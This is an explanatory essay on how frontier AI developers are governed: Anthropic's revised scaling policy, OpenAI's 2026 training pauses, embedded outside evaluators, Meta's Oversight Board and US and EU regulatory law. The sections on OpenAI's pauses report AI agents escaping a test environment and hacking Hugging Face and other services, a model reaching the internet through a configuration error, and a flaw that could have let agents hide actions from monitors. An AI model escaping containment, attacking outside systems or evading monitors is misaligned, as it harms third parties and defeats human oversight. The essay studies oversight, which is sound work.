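OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves the company free to settle some of them without either body. Under the Preparedness Framework, the evidence for public releases already goes to the advisory group, so the word "may" probably matters most for training and internal use.

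### How Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can take back a commitment by amending its own rules. The first version, from 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post announcing the policy, compared it to the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before selling a product. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar rules and compete to solve safety problems. According to a copy of the post on LessWrong, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic's progress outruns its ability to meet its safety requirements.

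Anthropic largely removed that promise in Version 3.0 of its safety policy, released in February 2026. Just Security reports that the earlier commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place had "virtually disappeared".

Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could object but had no vote on the text. To do more, they would have had to use their power over directors, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about wording. Employees who had joined Anthropic partly because of the policy's commitments had no formal say, and neither did the public it was meant to protect.

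Anthropic called the policy voluntary and said that the new version kept what had worked, improved the rest and made the company's decisions more transparent. Just Security quotes a blunter explanation from the company's chief scientist, who said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused while three rivals carried on, the public might face almost as much risk as before, and the most cautious of the four companies would have fallen behind.

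Just Security accuses Anthropic of "quietly gutting" its central safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy with an explanation. But competition can't have surprised the company, because it was already hoping to influence its competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are pressing ahead and a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic withdrew its promise in those circumstances, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the old policy.

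Anthropic now relies more on published reasoning in place of the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Risk Reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's own model adds to that from other companies' models. Suppose three competitors already sell models that could help an amateur make a weapon. A fourth model from Anthropic might add little to the danger, so Anthropic could report that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high and still release it.

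If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve it. This gives the trustees a say over individual models, which they otherwise lack. But that say comes from a company policy, so it is easier to remove than their power to elect directors, which the certificate of incorporation protects.

OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under both policies, developers assess how much risk one more dangerous model would add. The public faces the combined risk from all of them, and each developer can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

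Anthropic has since amended its policy twice more. Version 3.1, issued on 2 April, clarified the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, after readers had pointed out unclear wording. Version 3.2, issued on 29 April, lets the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Within about nine weeks, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, clarified a definition and added a check. If each change had needed approval from 85% of shareholders, the promise might have survived, but Anthropic would also have struggled to clarify the definition.

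### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from tasks in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, and then considered each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release.

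On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls.

The September pause followed a smaller incident in which a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after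 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI stopped | Cause | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The attack and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
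| Training and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet in September | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs and better monitoring |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in internal tests | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting the company's safety standards |

OpenAI's accounts of the August pauses attribute every step to the company as a whole. *Pacing model development* does not say who ordered the two-week pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not say who lifted the hold on the largest run. Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra did not identify the decision-maker either. The chief executive may have acted on the advisory group's recommendation, or the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the formal checks worked or whether management would have stopped without them.

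The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This rule seems to apply to Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Together, these policies suggest that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August unless adequate safeguards were already specified. OpenAI instead let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest security controls and kept many other tasks on hold.

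OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the new controls satisfied it and decided when to resume. It could reasonably argue that those controls were the safeguards the rule required, and that some work on Astra was necessary to find out how dangerous the model was. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it designated Astra as its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, found the safeguards sufficient for release.

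OpenAI reported that the pauses brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. A pause that ends when the work is safe protects people better than one that ends on a fixed date, as long as somebody reliable judges the work's safety.

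Outside checks on that judgement were limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so in Pettit's terms nobody outside could contest the restart.

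OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the two training pauses that internal review can stop a release. The pauses followed breaches, whereas OpenAI's researchers found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before the public could use it.

Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The company's earlier promise to pause had ended nine months before. Anthropic could still choose to delay without it, but outsiders no longer had a published standard to cite if the company chose to carry on.

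### Giving staff an emergency brake

In August OpenAI gave the people on duty the job of stopping an AI agent that is attacking another company's computers, which a committee that meets every few weeks can't do. When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who want to keep a run going must therefore show that it is safe, and a reasonable doubt is enough to stop it.

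*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report from The Insider, describes a central system called Control Room that OpenAI had added by November. Every research task has an identification number, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, Control Room refuses permission, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests for research on frontier models are blocked until engineers restore it. The system also accepts a stop command from a monitor, a second AI model that watches the one in training.

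Any task in which a model acts as an AI agent must also have an approved safety case, an argument that the work is safe enough to begin. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported in September that the company regarded safety cases as a goal and was still writing a framework for them. The guidelines OpenAI published that month covered reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release.

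These powers are quick to use but narrow. A researcher on night duty can stop a training run without asking the chief executive, which is more immediate authority than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. But management gave staff that authority and can take it away by changing an internal procedure. Stopping a run also rarely does much harm if the alarm proves false, since the team can restart it, whereas delaying a product for months affects customers and revenue.

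### A limit for every developer

Like Anthropic's chief scientist, OpenAI has complained about the disadvantage of acting alone. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing training weakened its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards.

Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed a limit. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even an AI system that faithfully follows human intentions if they no longer understood what it was doing. They also argue that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

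A common limit would weaken the argument that one company's pause only helps its rivals, but developers would need a shared way to measure their models. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and adding other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

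## Evaluators, auditors and oversight boards invited by companies

When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, nobody outside the company could contest the restart. A company can invite outsiders to check its decisions, either by contract or by public promise. Shareholders don't normally vote on the invitation, and the company can usually withdraw it or let it lapse.

Companies can give outside reviewers powers ranging from advice to a veto. Advisers give opinions that the company may ignore. Evaluators with access can study unreleased models and test results and reach their own view. If they also have a right to publish, they can make their findings public, unless the company reserves the right to approve or cut their report. A company may also promise to answer reviewers' recommendations in public, to follow them in particular cases, or to release nothing without the reviewers' agreement.

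If a company breaks a contract to obey an outside body's decisions, a court will normally order it to pay compensation rather than to carry out the decision. Rights attached to a special class of shares, such as those held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are easier to enforce.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The fullest precedent is the Oversight Board that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched in 2019 to hear appeals about posts the company had removed or left up. If the Board rules that a post should return, Meta must restore it unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta may decline them.

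Meta funds its Oversight Board through a purpose trust, the legal form Anthropic later used for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust funds a separate company, which has contracts with the Board's members. Meta therefore can't stop their pay after a ruling it dislikes, though it can refuse to add money when the trust runs low.

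A formation committee chose the Oversight Board's first members. The Board's membership committee now proposes new members after checking their qualifications and background, and the trustees appoint them for three-year terms, renewable twice. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she ruled on a post. Meta keeps some influence over appointments and removals because it appoints the trustees.

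In its best-known case, the Board made Meta fix a defective decision, but Meta chose the new penalty and when to end it. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and in 2023 Meta decided on its own to let Trump return.

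Meta can't rewrite the Oversight Board's charter alone, but it can rewrite the content rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 it relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. The Board also judges cases against international human rights law, which Meta can't change. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) consider an outside standard of this kind essential. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models mainly against frameworks they wrote themselves.

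Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report that it has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That rate is respectable for advice, but we can learn little from it about how Meta treats the expensive recommendations, because a small concession counts as adoption "in part" and a minor change to an appeals form counts as much as a new policy. The binding rulings cost Meta even less, since restoring one post costs almost nothing. Holding back a frontier model for two months could cost billions of dollars, so Meta's obedience over posts is weak evidence that an AI company would obey a similar body over a release.

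A wrong decision about a post is also easier to repair than one about publishing a model's weights. The Board often rules weeks or months after a post appears, and Meta can still restore the post. A ruling on weights would have to come before publication.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and members who can be removed only for cause. These bodies would publish reasons for their decisions, and the company would have to respond publicly even to non-binding advice. By these standards, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does poorly on openness, since its governing agreement isn't public, and on security of tenure, since its trustees serve one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos also want members from many parts of the world. That would bring in people who know something about life in rural Peru, for example,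 but farmers there still wouldn't have chosen them.

### Google's council, and the choices behind such bodies

In March 2019, Google announced a much weaker body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise on the ethics of AI and had no power over products. One member, Kay Coles James, led a right-wing think tank, and another, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company. Employees petitioned against the appointments, a third member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it could advise on anything.

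A company setting up an outside body has to decide its purpose, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Google's council failed because of its membership. A formation committee like Meta's, with time to vet candidates, might have foreseen the problem. If the company keeps choosing members after the first appointments, it can gradually change the body's direction without overruling it. Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. Larger boards can handle more cases but find it harder to agree.

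Staff on an internal oversight committee hear more about what the company is doing, but senior managers can dismiss them. A legally separate body is harder to dismiss and can sign a contract that binds the company, but it takes longer to learn how the company works. It also depends on information that the company may hold back, delay or bury in long documents. These problems are worse when members work part-time. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that held two official meetings a year, which would be far too few to follow the training of a frontier model.

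Rules for voting and meeting can prevent a board from acting. If the required majority is too high, the board will tend to do nothing. If it can meet only when the company asks, it can't respond to an emergency. A company that pays the members directly can also threaten to stop. Meta's advance payments to a trust reduce that danger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies had worked with outside evaluators for years before 2026, mostly on informal terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes early pilots in which Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave METR some non-public access and free computing power. It also calls for formal arrangements and firm commitments on access. Without them, a company could choose which version of a model outsiders tested and for how long.

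In September 2026 Amodei promised to go much further by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic and the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said the claim misdescribed some of its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before.

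By 15 October Anthropic had agreed terms with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish all the evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and employee-level access.

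SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, started at the lowest level. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Boero (2026) announced in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators, which fairly describes METR's terms but not SecureBio's.

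OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the company's monitoring. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

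The details of the terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains Transluce's conditions at length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
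| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, training results and partly trained models, within agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with selected tests and safety cases |
| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a company veto | Their own conclusions, in two reports | Results on released models only |
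| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined details; METR can publicly question a redaction | Confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because companies increasingly use their most capable models internally before deciding whether to sell them. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the public might not learn this until the model's release, or might never learn it.

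Critics focused on evaluators' access to staff. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. It may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluations are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

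Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are afraid will tell an evaluator less than her contract allows her to hear.

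Neither company has announced that any of these evaluators can stop a release or a training run. Transluce comes closest. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. The committee can halt a release, so a damaging report could lead to a halt if the committee agreed with Transluce and acted.

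A developer incorporated in Delaware could use section 122(18) to give an evaluator a real veto, as long as the evaluator held a share. Anthropic reasonably says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, because they might then profit from an approval. A share without economic rights, like the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, would avoid that problem. But an evaluator might have reason not to want a veto. METR, for example, would become responsible for the release as well as for the evidence, and it might find it awkward to publish later that a model it had approved was dangerous.

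Companies also invite government bodies to test their models. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies gave access voluntarily, and the institute could advise them but could not block either model. A developer can refuse to show the institute its next model. Unlike METR, however, the institute is funded by the British government, and only that government, which answers to Parliament, can abolish it.

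### A promise made by the whole industry

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
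3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It appoints no common auditor and sets no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, agree what that auditor may see and still comply. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until a legislature does so, a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord.

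The board committee is the most useful of the four layers because a board, unlike an auditor, can order management to act. Its value depends on what "independent" means, and a committee of directors who owe their seats to the chief executive would satisfy the text about as well as one chosen by a trust.

OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators' terms may well satisfy the Accord, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. A weak common standard can let a company that has promised more fall back on what everyone signed and still say that it kept a commitment.

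The leading companies also want a shared body to set standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had been discussing one, and OpenAI confirmed the discussions two days later. By 24 September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) explains that the body would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release, and that the companies were still considering whether it should evaluate models itself.

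The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most American brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to that authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A body that three AI companies founded alone would have none of this, and a company that disliked a standard could leave. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had proposed a body backed by the American government.

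A shared body could still improve on separate contracts, because developers couldn't choose more lenient evaluators if they all had to satisfy the same ones on the same terms. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should take responsibility for its own products. If a standard binds only the companies willing to accept it, they will have the same complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI already make about pausing alone.

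### What it costs to dismiss an evaluator

None of the bodies discussed so far can veto a model's release. The table ranks the powers they do have from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Who has it | How the company can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Google's 2019 council; Axon's ethics board | Ignore the advice or dissolve the body |
| Access, with the company's approval needed to publish | SecureBio at Anthropic | Refuse approval |
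| Access, with publication subject to limits | METR at Anthropic; Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Remove evidence from the report, or decline to renew the agreement |
| A public answer to recommendations | The Oversight Board, on Meta's rules | Give reasons for refusing |
| A binding decision in a single case | The Oversight Board, on posts | Change the rule for later cases, or stop adding to the trust |
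| A veto over release | None of them | |

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. An AI company that hires its own evaluators and can dismiss them seems to be in the same position. On this view, the evaluators have no authority over the company and are closer to consultants whose advice it has agreed to hear.

The usual reply is that publicity would deter a company from dismissing its evaluators, even if it had no reason to fear a court. If Anthropic removed METR's team the week before a major release, journalists, customers and legislators would ask what the team had found.

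The evidence for the reply is mixed. In 2022, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones for use in schools, without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid the public outcry. Publicity achieved a pause that the board's advice could not, but it also ended the board, and members can resign only once. At Google, by contrast, the public controversy was about the council's own members, so the easiest way for the company to end it was to dissolve the council.

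The terms agreed in 2026 suggest that a public promise has some effect. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October, before Reuters reported the dispute over publication, so the report can't have caused the change. Amodei's public pledge the month before may have made a veto over METR's findings hard to defend. But Altman had made a similar pledge, and OpenAI still offered its evaluators less than he had promised. That same week, according to ITPro, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", which gave the company good reason to want outsiders to vouch for it. Critics noticed the shortfall, but the pilots went ahead on OpenAI's terms.

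Publicity protects evaluators best against open dismissal, but a company seldom needs to dismiss them openly because it can let the arrangement lapse. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI ends after six weeks regardless of the findings. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could drop the plan without dismissing anyone. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. Nothing suggests that Transluce will do so, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive a dispute with one developer. But neither evaluator can replace access to the models, which the developers control.

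Rights to describe the limits of an assessment are therefore more useful than they may seem. Apollo can say how redactions weakened its evidence. If OpenAI denied Transluce the results of a crucial test, Transluce would report the refusal, and readers would know to be suspicious. But the report could not delay the model's release if it came out afterward.

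## Authority held by governments and licensed regulators

A developer can let its agreement with an evaluator lapse, but if a statute gives an agency the power to halt a model, the developer must obey a halt order whether or not it agreed to supervision. The agency's officials also hold delegated authority. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives the agency a task, and the agency may leave part of the work to private experts. In the United States and the European Union, constitutional law limits what can be delegated at each step and affects who can revoke that authority.

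### What Congress may hand over

Locke thought a legislature could not delegate its power to make laws. American courts let Congress do so if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928, in a case about letting the president adjust tariffs. Congress could probably tell an agency to block any model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, because a court could check the agency's decisions against that standard. A statute that told the agency to regulate AI however it liked would be harder to defend.

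The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an "intelligible principle" to guide delegated power only twice, both times in 1935. In one of those cases, *Schechter Poultry*, trade groups drafted codes of fair competition that became law once the president approved them. The Court objected that Congress had given the president almost no standard for deciding which codes to approve. If Congress let AI companies draft a safety code for the president to sign, it would have to specify what the code must achieve.

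The Court confirmed in 2025 that the test remains easy to pass. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, challengers argued that Congress had set no limit on a charge that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecommunications companies to support services for rural areas, schools and others. The Court upheld the charge by six votes to three, because the statute describes the services to support and allows the FCC to collect only what is sufficient for them. The Court also allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's estimates of how much money it will need, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

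Private bodies have less room to make decisions themselves, as two older coal cases show. Under a 1935 statute, the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours, and the agreement then bound every other producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then passed a new law. Boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

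The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed could resemble either coal scheme. If Congress made the body's rules automatically binding on Meta and xAI, three companies would be regulating their rivals. If a federal agency could reject or rewrite the rules the body proposed, the arrangement would resemble the 1940 scheme. The agency would still need staff who understood the proposals, or it would approve whatever the companies sent.

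Courts expect Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not safely infer a power to license frontier models from an old consumer-protection statute. Developers might also challenge a licensing law by arguing that having to get permission before publishing a model restricts free speech. Courts have accepted some systems of prior approval, including film licensing, when officials had to decide quickly and a judge could promptly review the decision. A short deadline and a right of appeal would therefore help a licensing law survive in court. They would also let developers contest decisions, as Pettit thinks people subject to power should be able to do.

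### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For ninety years, Congress could protect members of some federal agencies from dismissal. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for a reason such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, despite this rule. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the rule was unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

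The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. Executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing them in federal court. A federal AI regulator would probably do all three. On the same day, the Court allowed Congress to keep protecting the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from dismissal at will because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

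The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution has no clause about removal and that independent agencies date to 1887. They also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

The ruling supports majority rule in one way. If a regulator lets a dangerous model onto the market, voters can blame the president, who could have replaced her. But a regulator who wants to halt a model made by one of the president's allies must now consider whether she could lose her job. Raz's argument for deferring to a regulator is strongest when she is free of the pressures that distort a developer's judgement, and the threat of dismissal could distort hers.

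Congress can still take back delegated power by rewriting the statute or abolishing the agency. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his own power. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could therefore create an AI regulator by simple majorities, but if the president vetoed a later bill to take the power back, 34 of the 100 senators could sustain the veto.

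Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or require enough votes that at least one member from the other party must agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or prevent it from acting. They could also help a president who did not want any model halted, since he could dismiss commissioners and leave their seats empty until the agency had too few members to act.

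### The European rule on handing power to agencies

The European Union's limits on delegation also began in heavy industry. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies run a scrap metal subsidy, which they funded by charging steel companies. One company, Meroni, refused to pay. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can review against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaties had not chosen.

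The Court relaxed this rule in 2014. An EU regulation had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, which oversees financial markets, to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall) in an emergency. The Court rejected Britain's argument that this gave the agency too much discretion, because the agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. The agency also had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly.

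By analogy, the EU could probably let a separate agency suspend an AI model in an emergency if the legislation defined the conditions with similar care. It would be riskier to let the agency decide in general how much danger Europeans should accept in return for better medicines. The EU's AI Act avoids most of this problem because the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, is part of the European Commission and not a separate agency.

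### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those are insufficient, or if independent scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

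Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores these demands up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer normally has two months to challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission's decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The courts may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

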